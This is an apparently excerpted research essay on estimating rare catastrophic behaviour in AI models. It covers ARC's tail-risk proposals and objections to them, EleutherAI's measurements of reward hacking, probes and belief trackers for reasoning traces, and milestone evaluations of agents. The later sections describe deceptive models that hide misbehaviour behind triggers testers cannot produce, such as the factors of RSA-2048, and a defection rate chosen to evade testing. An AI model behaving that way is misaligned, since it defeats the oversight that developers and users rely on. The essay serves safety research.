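2. Training has a limited budget. So a process with that budget had the information that distinguishes this model from a random network.
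3. A second process with a similar budget, running alongside the first, could use the same information to estimate what the model will do.
4. An estimator that developers can afford could therefore notice that a model is likely to cause a catastrophe deliberately, even if nobody can calculate the exact probability.

The Center calls training an "existence proof" of a process that is efficient enough and has the necessary information.

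The step from the second premise to the third is the most doubtful. The person who rigged the formula knew the secret setting. Gradient descent trains a network by making many small changes to its weights, chosen because they reduce errors on the training inputs. If the model never misbehaves on those inputs, the misbehaviour need not play any part in training. A full record of training determines the weights, and the weights determine what the model will do in 2032, but that doesn't mean anyone could work out that behaviour from the record with a reasonable amount of computation.

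There is a good reply to this in the case of deception. A deceptive model does well in training because it plans to get through training. A correct explanation of its good behaviour would have to include that plan, from which the betrayal can also be predicted. In an online discussion of the Center's research, one supporter made a related point about what an estimator may assume. Training somehow determines which facts a model should memorise and which it should derive from others, without anyone specifying this. If the estimator's own training worked the same way, it would assume only what the model assumes, which would not include "this model deceives people".

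David Matolcsi, who worked at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025, was not convinced. He found it unsurprising that training can learn which facts to memorise, since a preference for simple models that fit the data might explain it. But such a preference does not rule out models that scheme. The estimator would also have to explain the scheming reliably without also explaining the many other features of the model that don't affect its performance. The reply therefore seems fairly strong for a model whose good behaviour depends on its plan, but weak for a dangerous tendency that doesn't affect the model's performance in training.

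### Two readings of "knows"

Matolcsi had volunteered to write public explanations of ARC's plans. He kept putting this off because he could never describe the senior researchers' views in a way that sounded right to them. After leaving, he instead published a series of objections, which ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the obstacles to its research.

Matolcsi thinks the standard could mean two things. On one reading, it concerns probabilities implicit in the weights, which training put there because they helped the model perform. Researchers at the Center sometimes spoke of what gradient descent "knows" rather than what the model knows. Matolcsi admits that his explanation of this reading repeats phrases he half remembers. After a year of trying, he still could not say what it would mean for gradient descent to know the probability that a 100-word answer ends in a particular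 threat.

Gradient descent is a rule for adjusting numbers and has no beliefs, so "knows" must be shorthand, perhaps for what an algorithm could calculate with a similar amount of computation. Matolcsi's experience suggests that nobody at the Center had spelled this out by early 2025, though one person's failure to understand an idea is not strong evidence that the idea is confused.

The difficulty is worse when the model uses tools. The Center held at the time that an explanation of how a model succeeds with a search engine need only include what the model knows about the internet. But the Center also wanted to explain how well the model really performs, not how well it believes it performs. Suppose the model believes its calculator is perfect, but one result in 1,000 is wrong. Explaining the model's real performance would require including those errors, which an explanation limited to the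 model's knowledge would leave out. Matolcsi never understood how the two aims fit together.

On the other reading, the standard concerns the model's actual credence, such as a scheming model's probability that its signal will come. Matolcsi agrees that extracting this number would be extremely useful, but he sees no real difference between this and the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge, such as a model's belief about the colour of a ball when the model withholds it. He adds that passing distributions through the network would not help, because the number is present in the one run where the model makes its plan.

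The Center accepts part of this. It says in its post that detecting some deceptive models would require understanding their future inputs as well as the models do, and that this is closely related to eliciting latent knowledge. That loses some of the approach's appeal, because the Center recommends estimating tail risk partly on the grounds that the target is mathematically well defined, whereas eliciting latent knowledge involves informal concepts such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. A model's credence isn't well defined in this way until someone specifies how to identify it.

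### A correlation in the world

Matolcsi's best-known example is the model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. Suppose an analysis of the network has revealed this rule, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts, never together with another. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is

(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹²,

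or 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind things may also be more likely to write untrue ones. Say that a prompt with one of the properties has a 10 percent chance of having any given other one, and that prompts with two of them have the third half the time. The probability of all three is then

0.0002 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00001.

| How the properties combine | Probability of all three | Misbehaviour per billion prompts |
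|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 8 in a trillion | 0.008 |
| Correlated as above | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

A sample of 10,000 prompts barely helps to choose between these rows. Even if the last row is correct, the sample would contain no overlap between any of the properties about two-thirds of the time.

Analysing the network more carefully may not help either, because the correlation comes from the people who write the prompts. Matolcsi reports that the Center thinks nobody can hope to do better. If the weights encode nothing about the correlation, the estimator can multiply the three frequencies and still meet the standard, even though its answer in the last row is more than a million times too low.

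A language model probably does encode some links of this kind, because knowing that insults often come with false claims would help it predict the human-written text it was trained on. Meeting the standard therefore takes more than multiplying frequencies. But Matolcsi expects that in most cases of accidental misbehaviour the model doesn't know, in any sense, how often something will trigger it. He considers the Center's position reasonable, and infers that it means giving up on useful estimates for ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that occasionally turns hostile. He thinks many such failures are tolerable if they are too rare for a red team to find, except in AI systems that run critical infrastructure or a military unit.

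One way around the problem is to use the estimate only as a number to reduce in training, as in the Alignment Research Center's version of adversarial training. In a 2026 account of the plan, developers train the model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. Matolcsi thinks even simple versions could be useful. But someone still has to decide what counts as acceptably small, which requires knowing what the estimate means.

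### How the Center has replied

Much of the discussion has been about what Matolcsi calls empirical regularities, facts that a model picked up from data and that nothing inside the model explains. The usual example is that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". An estimator has to accept such facts as given. But if it could accept any fact as given, it could also accept that "this model behaves well when asked to", and would never check for deception. In early 2025, the Center had no rule for which facts an estimator may accept.

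An estimator also could not solve the problem by explaining as much as possible. Matolcsi imagines a model that knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. The standard includes the words "and no more" because an estimator that tried to connect the two facts might spend its whole budget on physics that the model never uses, and have nothing left for detecting deception.

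In 2026, a researcher who had returned to the Center gave a clearer answer by separating facts about computation from facts about data. If something follows from a computation, the estimator has to account for it. The Center was previously willing to treat the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. It now thinks an estimator should be able to work out how much losing the queen reduces a program's chance of winning against a given opponent, more accurately than playing out games would.

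The estimator would still learn facts about the outside world from data. It might learn, for example, that a calculator gives correct answers. The model learned everything it knows about the world because doing so reduced its training error, so an estimator that learns everything needed to predict that error should learn at least as much about the world.

The same reply explains why the estimator would not accept that the model behaves well. The world could in principle contain only inputs on which this particular model behaves well, but that hypothesis is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that prefers simple hypotheses would not adopt it. The link between "Barack" and "Obama", by contrast, takes only a tiny part of a model's parameters.

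This reply makes the first reading fairly definite. To know a probability as well as the model does is to learn from the same kind of data, under the same pressure to predict it, and then work out the consequences. For the three properties, that would be a real improvement on a sample of 10,000 prompts, because training data is vastly larger and may contain many overlaps. But a pattern that appears in one text in 100,000 has little effect on the average training error, so neither the model nor the estimator may learn it, and Matolcsi's inference still mostly holds for the rarest accidents.

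Another of the Center's researchers had hoped to postpone the issue by studying purely mathematical cases, such as those where a second network generates the inputs. After thinking it over, this researcher agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application can avoid empirical regularities. The second network would also have learned from real data, so it would raise the same questions.

The new position is also untested. The Center expects to be able to test it fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, but it cannot yet do that even for very small trained networks. Matolcsi welcomed the update but said he no longer followed the work closely enough to judge it.

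### Three ways to define success

A usable definition would let two people agree on whether an estimate had met the standard. One candidate is the best prediction that anyone could make from the weights at a fixed cost. For a single model this is no use, since a trivial program could print the right answer. The matching sampling principle avoids this by averaging over random contexts, and *Competing with sampling* has a version that averages over training runs as well. In this version, a training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s), and the explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into advice E(s). The estimator G has to satisfy

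average of (G(T(s), E(s), c) − truth)² ≤ (1/N) · average of Var,

where c is the context, a randomly chosen question about the model, and both averages run over s and c. The right-hand side is again the expected squared error of N random samples.

This is the most exact version of the standard so far, and it covers the rigged formula, because the advice could contain the secret setting. However, it averages the error over all questions, so rare questions have little effect. Suppose N is 1,000 and the ordinary questions have a variance of 1/4, which makes the right-hand side about 0.00025. If one question in a million is about sabotage, an estimator that answers zero when the truth is 1 adds only 0.000001 to the left-hand side. It could meet the standard and still be completely wrong about sabotage, which is what the developer wanted to know about.

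A simpler possible standard is the model's honest answer, the number it would give if it were trying to tell the truth. An estimate succeeds if it matches that number, even if the number is wrong. This works for a model that has thought about the question. For the hostile chatbot, there may be no number to match, and if the model makes one up when asked, matching it would be pointless.

An agent also reveals its credences by what it is willing to give up, so the standard could refer to the bets implied by a model's actions. Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's database wants to destroy the data, but can succeed only if it someday controls the sole backup. It could gain a small advantage now, but doing so would get it shut down. If the agent values the advantage at 1 and the sabotage at 1,000, and is sure that sabotage would work given the opportunity, then passing up the advantage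 implies a credence above one in 1,000 that the opportunity will come.

This definition doesn't require the agent to be honest or to have a number in mind. But one choice shows only that the credence multiplied by the value exceeds 1. An agent that values the sabotage at 10 million would make the same choice with a credence of one in a million. A tester could separate the credence from the value by offering many different choices, provided that the agent chose consistently and did not recognise the test.

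The definitions can give probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude. The table applies them to the three-property example, to the model in *Low Probability Estimation* that behaves normally until 2032, and to a version of the database agent. This agent would certainly use the backup if it had control of it, but it puts the chance of having control at one in a million because it doesn't know that the company plans to hand over control next month.

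| Definition | Three properties, true rate 1 in 100,000 | Model waiting for 2032 | Agent about to get the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction at fixed cost | 8 in a trillion, if neither weights nor training data reveal the correlation | How often a test input passes for 2032, probably tiny | How often the test inputs give it the backup |
| Honest answer | Probably no number | Close to 100 percent, if it expects to be running in 2032 | 1 in a million |
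| Implied bets | No number | Close to 100 percent, on the same condition | 1 in a million |

The credence of the model waiting for 2032 is far more informative than any estimate from today's inputs, because the model knows that the year will come. The database agent's credence is falsely reassuring, because the agent can use an opportunity it didn't foresee, and here the company knows more about the opportunity than the agent does. The developer should therefore get the probability of an opportunity from whoever has the best information, which may be the company or the agent, and find out separately what the agent would do with one. "And no more" is a sensible limit on what to demand of an analysis of the network, but it shouldn't limit the final estimate.

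## Rare behaviour at the end of long reasoning traces

The database agent would probably write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it deleted anything. In the tests with known probabilities, Wu and Hilton's events concern a single token, and Yang and colleagues checked outputs of at most 50 tokens. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action, can run to 10,000 tokens or more. At that length, errors too small to notice over 50 tokens can make an estimate badly wrong.

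### How small errors build up

The model samples each token from the output of one pass through the network and reads it in the next pass. A network with 32 layers that writes 10,000 tokens therefore performs up to 320,000 layers of computation in sequence. Methods that compute estimates from a network's internals already perform poorly at much smaller depths. On random networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the Alignment Research Center's cumulant propagation did worse than sampling.

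Each token is also a discontinuous choice. At temperature 0, if "keep" has a score of 7.01 and "delete" has 7.00, the model writes "keep". A change of 0.02 in either score can reverse this and change the rest of the trace. At temperature 1 the probabilities change smoothly, but the next pass still receives only one of the two words as input. A bell curve fitted to both cases would be centred on an average of the two, which the network never receives.

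Suppose an estimator makes every token of some trace 1 percent too likely. For a trace of 10,000 tokens, its estimate is too high by a factor of

1.01^10,000 ≈ 10⁴³.

This is a pessimistic case. If the errors were independent and each was equally likely to be 1 percent too high or too low, most would cancel, and the total would typically be off by a factor of about 2.7. Many tokens also don't affect how the trace ends. But approximations often err consistently in one direction, and then their errors don't cancel. The bell curve, for example, underestimates how often extreme activations occur.

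Importance weights degrade in the same way, because the weight of a text is a product over its tokens. Researchers who train language models on samples from an older version of the same model meet this problem all the time. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on such training, notes that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with length. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) refers to the problem as the curse of the horizon and tracks it with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative:

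effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In a simple model, the ratios of the two probabilities at each token are independent, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average squared ratio is then 1.01, so the average squared weight of a text with T tokens is 1.01ᵀ. The effective sample size is therefore about the number of samples divided by 1.01ᵀ.

| Length in tokens | Share of samples that count | Samples needed for an effective 100 |
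|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 160 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 14,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10⁴³ | 10⁴⁵ |

If the standard deviation were 1 percent, about 37 percent of the samples would still count at 10,000 tokens. Importance sampling over long traces is therefore possible in principle, but the proposal has to stay very close to the original model wherever the wording does not matter. A difference that raises the probability of every harmful text by the same factor does not harm the estimate. But a model altered to misbehave will also tend to prefer slightly different words throughout, and over thousands of tokens this irrelevant variation dominates the weights.

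Angell and colleagues avoid most of this variation by altering only the first few tokens, but those tokens must then be enough to make the failure common.

### From one pass to a chain of thought

A commenter on the Center's proposal for estimating tail risk objected that methods designed for a single pass would not carry over to chains of thought. The objection also applies to the catastrophe detector that checks the model. If the detector is a weaker model supervising a stronger one, developers would want it to examine each part of an action, question the stronger model about it and look for inconsistencies in the answers, all of which takes long reasoning.

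The commenter's technical doubt was that choosing the top token at each step breaks up the smooth calculation that layer-by-layer methods rely on. In a single pass, the estimator can also try to show that the activations never enter some dangerous region, but a useful chain of thought has to enter such regions, because a careful checker should raise suspicions before dismissing them. The estimator would then have to show that the reasoning always reaches the right verdict even after entering those regions. The commenter doubted that any of the Center's ideas could do this, but admitted not having thought about it much.

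One of the Center's researchers agreed that there is a gap but thought it was probably not that bad. In the researcher's view, estimating the behaviour of a single pass is already very hard and will require an estimator that can handle the concepts the network is using. A chain of thought would then need more of the same kind of estimation. For instance, a model might express the decision to delete a database in millions of different ways, but an estimator that could recognise the decision itself would only have to track one possibility.

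This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on solving the easier problem first, and the Center cannot yet explain even very small trained networks. Until it can, nobody can say how much harder it would be to explain a chain of thought.

Tools also bring facts about the outside world into the trace. If an agent breaks into a server whenever it finds a leaked password, the rate of break-ins can change suddenly because the agent finds more or fewer leaked passwords, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

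The Center's researcher suggested two ways to handle tools such as Python. The estimator could replace the tool with the model's own expectations about what the tool will return, or it could learn regularities in how the tool behaves. The researcher suspected the two might be equivalent. They would differ in the password case if the agent expected one search in 10,000 to find a password, but one in ten actually did. An estimate based on the agent's expectations would then be 1,000 times too low, although it would satisfy the model-relative standard.

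### Ten random words

Matolcsi proposed a test question for any method of low-probability estimation. If ChatGPT is prompted with ten words picked independently and at random from an English dictionary, what is the probability that its reply is at least 100 words long and ends with "I want to kill you"?

The question avoids several of the usual difficulties, because anyone can sample from the input distribution and a short program can check whether a reply qualifies. Matolcsi still thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible, because there are so many unlikely ways the model could come to write a story with this ending within 100 words.

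A tester could do better than counting by adapting the method Yang and colleagues used to get their reference values. The tester would take an ordinary reply and find every point where adding the threat would make the reply at least 100 words long. They would then calculate the probability, at each of those points, that the model writes the threat next and then stops, and add up these probabilities.

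With some invented numbers, it is easy to see how this can fail. Suppose that in an ordinary reply the threat has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ at each of 200 points, or 2 × 10⁻¹³ in total. One reply in 10 million, however, turns into a story about a murderer, and there the threat has a 1 percent chance of being the last line. These stories contribute

10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹

to the probability, which is 5,000 times as much as all the ordinary replies together. A tester who samples 10,000 replies will almost certainly see no such story, and will report a very consistent estimate that is 5,000 times too low.

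The probability of the last few words is easy to estimate, but it is hard to estimate how often the first 95 words lead to a situation where a threat would be natural. Longer traces give such situations more opportunities to arise.

### Estimating reward hacking from the start of a trace

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate how often GPT-OSS-20b, a reasoning model, cheats on programming problems. Each problem came with a flawed checker and a hint about the flaw. An "exploit" is a solution that passes the flawed checker but fails a secure one, which is a form of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The model gradually learned to cheat as the researchers trained it on other kinds of exploit, so they could compare estimates made while exploits were rare with its later behaviour.

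The method is importance sampling on the beginning of the trace. It has three steps:

1. Train a copy of the model, the donor, on exploits without any reasoning.
2. Let the donor reason about a problem before solving it, and keep the first few words of that reasoning.
3. Give these words to the original model as the start of its own reasoning, let it finish, and check whether the solution is an exploit.

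Every exploit then counts with a weight equal to the prefix's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the donor.

The donor was never trained on reasoning text, so the researchers hoped its reasoning would still resemble what the original model would write. Its five-word prefixes were more likely under the original model than the alternatives were, with an average log-probability of −15.8, compared with −28.8 for prefixes written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −44.5 for those from a donor based on a different model. The donor's prefixes also led to exploits in 4.1 percent of attempts, compared with 0.5 percent for Claude's.

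To measure the true rates early in training, the researchers ran the model without a prefix 64 times on every problem. The table compares these rates with the estimates at several checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
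| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were roughly two to five orders of magnitude too low. The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is based on very few exploits, but that cannot explain errors this large. The estimates came close to the true rate only once exploits were common enough to count directly. Even then, some estimates were above 100 percent, which can happen when a few samples have very large weights.

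When the researchers searched the reasoning behind the exploits at checkpoint 15 for words such as "cheat" and "bypass", they found none in 62.5 percent of the traces. In the rest, such words typically appeared about three-quarters of the way through. By checkpoint 44, only 17 percent of the exploits lacked them. The early exploits looked like accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that the checker wrongly accepted. This contradicted the method's assumption that, when exploits are rare, the model is most likely to produce one by first reasoning about how to do it. Prefixes about cheating could not account for exploits of this kind, so the estimates missed most of the probability.

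A search for particular words may overlook some deliberate cheating. Still, the result is a good example of under-coverage in a realistic setting, and it suggests that the method may suit deliberate misbehaviour better than accidents. Four of the more complicated exploit types provide a partial test. None of them occurred before checkpoint 25, where the estimate was 0.08 percent and the measured rate was 0.10 percent. But the earlier estimates for these exploits were erratic, rising from 2 in a trillion at checkpoint 1 to 7 in 100,000 at checkpoint 6, then falling to 9 in 100 million at checkpoint 15. About 4,000 runs without an exploit are consistent with all three of these estimates.

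Prefix length was also a problem for EleutherAI. Longer prefixes produced exploits more often, at a rate of 18.6 percent for 100 words, but shorter ones usually gave higher estimates when they produced any exploits. In traces from donors based on the other model, Qwen 3, the exploit often did not come up until halfway through the reasoning or later. Steering with these traces could take more than 1,000 words of prefix, which made the variance extremely high, so the researchers had to start the prefixes where the exploit first came up.

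The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The researchers tried to predict from the first few checkpoints which kinds of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10 percent. By the second cutoff, ranking the kinds by the slope of their estimates placed every one that later exceeded 10 percent above every one that did not. With Claude's prefixes, the ranking was no better than chance.

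However, there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative ones came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI acknowledges that telling these models from the positive cases is much easier than predicting whether a single training run will go wrong. A developer could treat a rising trend as a warning, but could not use trends to show that a model cheats less than once in a million attempts.

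### Forecasting how a trace will end

Several groups have had more success with a different but closely related task, predicting from a partial trace how it will end. Let g be the probability that the behaviour eventually occurs, given the trace so far. Before the model has written anything, g is the probability the tester wants to estimate, and at every later point the average of g over ordinary traces still equals that probability. A forecaster that always predicted g exactly would therefore also give the tester the exact probability of the behaviour.

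Yang and colleagues point out that this makes the perfect forecaster just as hard to obtain. Computing g exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ of them for a ten-token output. Learning g from examples is also hard because there are too few cases, as there are when training a probe for rare sabotage.

The existing forecasters were trained on common outcomes. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, used probes to predict whether seven reasoning models would give a harmful answer. The score of a probe that read one token at a time was unreliable, moving by an average of 0.26 from each token to the next. Probes that used the strongest activation so far in each dimension ranked a harmful case above a harmless one 92.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 72 percent for probes that used only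 the last token.

The probes also worked to some extent when the written reasoning gave no warning. In 3 to 12 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test set, the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful. The probes caught roughly 40 percent of cases where the reasoning and the answer disagreed, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. This is useful for monitoring, but in a million runs with one harmful answer, the same threshold would produce about 50,000 false alarms and the probes would have about a 40 percent chance of catching the harmful answer. The number of alarms would be almost the same whether the true rate was one in a million or one in a billion.

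Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained some probes on existing texts by asking the model whether each text was harmful, so they needed no examples of the model giving harmful answers. In how well they ranked cases, these probes were within 3 percentage points of probes trained on the model's own answers for five of the seven models, but 10 and 12 points worse for the two Gemma models. A developer could therefore build a probe for a rare behaviour that the model has never shown, though its scores would still have to be calibrated some other way.

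Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, aim at the probability itself. Their tracker starts with a belief about whether the trace will reach the right answer and updates it after each segment. Apart from a correction for changes along the way, each update has the form

new log odds = old log odds + log( Pr[evidence | success] / Pr[evidence | failure] ).

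The evidence can be a confidence score, a phrase such as "let me check", or a pattern in the activations. Using only confidence scores, the tracker gave more accurate probabilities than a moving average in all nine main settings, but it ranked the traces less well than the best simple baseline in eight of them. Between 28 and 71 percent of the traces ended in a wrong answer, so there were plenty of failures for learning the two probabilities in the formula.

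The same formula would be unreliable for a rare failure. Suppose the odds of sabotage start at one in a million, and the tracker detects 20 signs that are each twice as likely in a trace that ends in sabotage. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, which raises them to about even. If all 20 reflect a single fact about the trace, they should only double the odds, to two in a million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that successive observations in their traces overlap heavily and that the tracker's assumption of independence is wrong. They can correct for this with common failures by comparing the tracker's estimates with what happened, but they would have almost no examples of a one-in-a-million failure to use for that comparison.

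Testers can skip the trace by making the model answer at once and reading the probability of each answer, but this can give different results from letting the model reason first. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut off the reasoning of five open models after every tenth of the trace, forced them to choose an option in a multiple-choice test, and recorded the probability of each option. On difficult science questions, accuracy was 31 to 42 percent with no reasoning and 49 to 73 percent with the full trace. When they substituted reasoning from another question, accuracy stayed flat or fell, so the improvement came from the content of the trace.

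Unlike counting, the method can measure very small probabilities without waiting for the answer to occur. But a probability measured before the reasoning describes how the model would answer without reasoning, and the probability of the same answer afterwards could be much higher or lower. A probability measured at the end applies only to that trace, so the tester still needs enough traces to include the rare ones that matter, as with the ten random words. Ballon and colleagues also found that confidence rose along the trace for wrong answers as well as right ones, so high confidence late in a trace does not mean that the answer is right.

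These forecasts are too crude to average into an estimate, but they could help to decide which traces to continue. Weighted Ensemble sampling, the method of Liu and colleagues, stays unbiased no matter how poor its measure of progress is, so a bad forecast would only make it less efficient. The method has not yet been tested on long reasoning traces.

### Milestones for agents

Researchers studying AI agents faced the same problem earlier, because agents may take hundreds of steps and rarely complete a difficult task. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed two ways to estimate how often an agent would succeed at something dangerous, such as acquiring resources for itself. One of them, the milestone method, divides the task into stages, starts the agent from a prepared state at each stage, and multiplies the success rates. It resembles splitting, except that the tester prepares the starting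 states instead of saving them from the agent's own runs.

In the other method, called expert best-of-N, a person guides the agent by choosing the best of N proposed actions, and the estimate is reduced to account for the help. If each choice is treated as a one-in-N chance, for example, the estimate can easily be too low. If three of ten proposals would have worked, the right factor is 0.3 instead of 0.1. Over five such steps, the estimate would be 3⁵, or 243, times too low.

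Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that the milestone method and expert best-of-N both gave less noisy estimates than naive sampling but added bias. The milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks because its assumptions were too restrictive. Expert best-of-N underestimated it on every task, and by more, which the researchers attributed to the way it corrects for the expert's help. When the capability is dangerous, such underestimates make an agent seem safer than it is. The tests used tasks that agents completed often enough to measure a true rate, so the size of the bias for very rare successes is unknown.

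Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, examined what a tester can conclude if the agent fails every time. They took one of Phuong and colleagues' results, in which two early Gemini models each failed ten times at each of four milestones. Forty failures at the complete task would only show, with 97.5 percent confidence, that the success rate is below about 8.8 percent. If the four stages are independent, the same number of failures at the milestones gives a bound of

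0.088⁴ ≈ 6 in 100,000.

The lower bound comes entirely from the multiplication, and it applies to one complete attempt. An agent in deployment may try many times, and its chance of success then depends on what it loses when it fails. With B tries at individual milestones, k milestones and a small success probability p at each, the chance of completing the task is roughly

- Bpᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start
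- (Bp)ᵏ/k! if the agent keeps all its progress

If a task has four milestones, each with a 1 percent chance per try, the probability of completing it within 100 tries is about one in a million if each failure erases all progress and about 2 percent if failures erase none. An agent that can save files or leave notes for itself may be closer to the second case. For the Gemini record, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues could guarantee a completion probability below 1 percent for up to 185 tries if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if they erase none.

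These guarantees hold only if the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in deployment than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The test cannot check this. An agent that reaches a stage by its own route may have learned something that makes the next stage easier, or it may skip a milestone. One hidden condition, such as whether the agent has found a certain password, may also decide several stages at once. Multiplying the stages' success rates would then give far too low an estimate, as with the model that runs several checks on the factors of RSA-2048.

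## Triggers that no test distribution contains

Even a perfect estimator could miss a model that behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and then behaves badly. A deceptive model behaves well until it detects a sign that testing is over, and it is least likely to be caught if its testers cannot fake that sign. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, invented the RSA-2048 example to show how adversarial training can fail. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post about research that Christiano advised, discusses the example under the name of conditional defection.

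A laptop can multiply two 309-digit numbers and check whether the product is RSA-2048. Nobody had factored RSA-2048 when the post appeared, although its author expected someone to publish the factors eventually. A red team could therefore read the whole rule in the model's weights and still be unable to write a prompt that triggers it.

### An accurate estimate of the wrong thing

Two of the 10³⁰⁹ possible strings of 309 digits are factors of RSA-2048. If a trillion prompts each contained 10,000 random strings of this length, the probability that a factor appeared anywhere would be about 2 × 10⁻²⁹³. Prompts written by people are no better, since people don't know the factors. So an estimator that puts the rate of misbehaviour triggered by a factor at practically zero is right for any distribution that testers can sample from today.

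The model may be 90 percent sure that someone will publish the factors while it is still in use, perhaps after building a large quantum computer. The factors would then appear in news reports and soon in thousands of prompts. If the model is certain to act on them, its credence that it will misbehave is also 90 percent, which is hundreds of orders of magnitude above the rate on test inputs. The two numbers are consistent because the rate describes inputs that testers can produce now, and the credence describes inputs that will arrive later.

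A model that misbehaved at random would be easier to catch. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model that cannot tell testing from deployment and gains only if it misbehaves at least once in deployment. Assume that any misbehaviour in testing ends its chances. If it faces m test runs and n real ones, and behaves well on each with probability q, its best choice of q maximises

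qᵐ · (1 − qⁿ).

With a million test runs and a billion real ones, such a model should misbehave about 7 times in a billion runs. It would then have a 99.3 percent chance of passing every test and a 99.9 percent chance of misbehaving at least once in deployment. But its failure rate in testing is also 7 in a billion, which a good enough estimator could detect, whereas the RSA-2048 model has no comparable rate.

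A trigger is most dangerous if testers cannot produce it but it is likely to arrive anyway.

| Trigger | Can testers produce it? | Will it arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| The factors of RSA-2048 | Not by any publicly known practical method | Probably, one day |
| A text whose 512-bit hash is all zeros | No | Almost certainly never |
| Convincing evidence that the year is 2032 | Only imitations | Yes |
| An attacker's secret password | Only by guessing | Whenever the attacker chooses |

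The hash trigger came up in an online discussion of Christiano's example. Nobody has proved that a text with this hash exists, so a red team could not show that the model would ever misbehave. But such a model would be almost harmless in practice.

### Widening the distribution

The Alignment Research Center suggests two ways to make a test distribution more likely to contain catastrophic inputs. One is to add noise to the training inputs. In the limit, every possible input becomes equally likely, so the distribution contains any trigger that exists. However, these catastrophic inputs may look nothing like those that would arrive in practice. The Center still thinks making a model safer on random inputs might make it somewhat safer in use.

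Noise does not help with RSA-2048, because a string with 308 correct digits out of 309 is as harmless as any other wrong answer. Random text is also far more likely to contain a jailbreak than a factor. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular 20-token jailbreak has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of appearing at a given place, which is over 200 orders of magnitude higher than the probability of a factor. So even an estimator that could measure such small probabilities would mostly measure how easy the model is to jailbreak.

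The Center also suggests using a red team, perhaps helped by other AI systems, as the random source of inputs. This could work for the fake newspapers from 2032, since the team has some small chance of getting every detail right. But a team that cannot factor RSA-2048 can do little better than guess random digits.

The Center admits that these measures would not catch every deceptive model. If a model knows that a certain input is coming, but the red team doesn't know about it or can't write it, the team can't find out how the model will respond to it. In the Center's other example, a model predicts the future from obscure sociological principles. The team could easily type the input but would not know which of countless possible futures to describe.

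For such cases, the Alignment Research Center falls back on the model-relative standard, applied to future inputs. One of its researchers reports that the group has spent very little time on real-world input distributions but now sees them as a series of limited technical questions. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean. The method estimates the mean from samples, then uses that estimate and the network's weights to calculate the network's average output. This gives a smaller error than averaging the network's outputs on the same samples.

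An estimator could not learn from samples of past prompts that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear in a future prompt, because none of the samples contains them. It would have to learn this from what people write about progress in factoring, as the model presumably did.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

Christiano's own proposal is to make the red team's job easier. The team may describe an input without producing it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses the term "pseudo-input" for such a description and judges its importance by

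Pr[an input fits the description] × Pr[misbehaviour, given that it fits],

where both probabilities refer to deployment. For the RSA-2048 model, this is 0.9 × 1, the same as the model's own credence.

Some descriptions would make any model look bad, such as "inputs that would make the model try to kill everyone". Christiano would exclude these by restricting what counts as a description. The post instead relies on the first probability, the chance that a real input fits the description, because a description matters little when that chance is low.

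Both probabilities are hard to estimate. The first requires a good forecast of deployment, and sampling inputs can't measure the second. The post proposes that a strengthened version of the model make these judgements, because it should know about every trigger the original knows about. People would be involved at least at the beginning. The proposal works only if the strengthened version is honest, which is hard to guarantee when the original may be deceptive.

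Developers who lack the triggering input could also try editing the network. In the online discussion, a commenter pointed out that a rule such as "if someone has factored RSA-2048, behave badly" needs only a small change to become "behave badly". A developer could therefore distrust any model that a small edit makes hostile. The commenter acknowledged that this test might wrongly flag a harmless model that can predict what a hostile opponent would do. A deceptive model could also hide the check so well that only a very large edit would trigger the behaviour.

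### Getting the bad context out of the model

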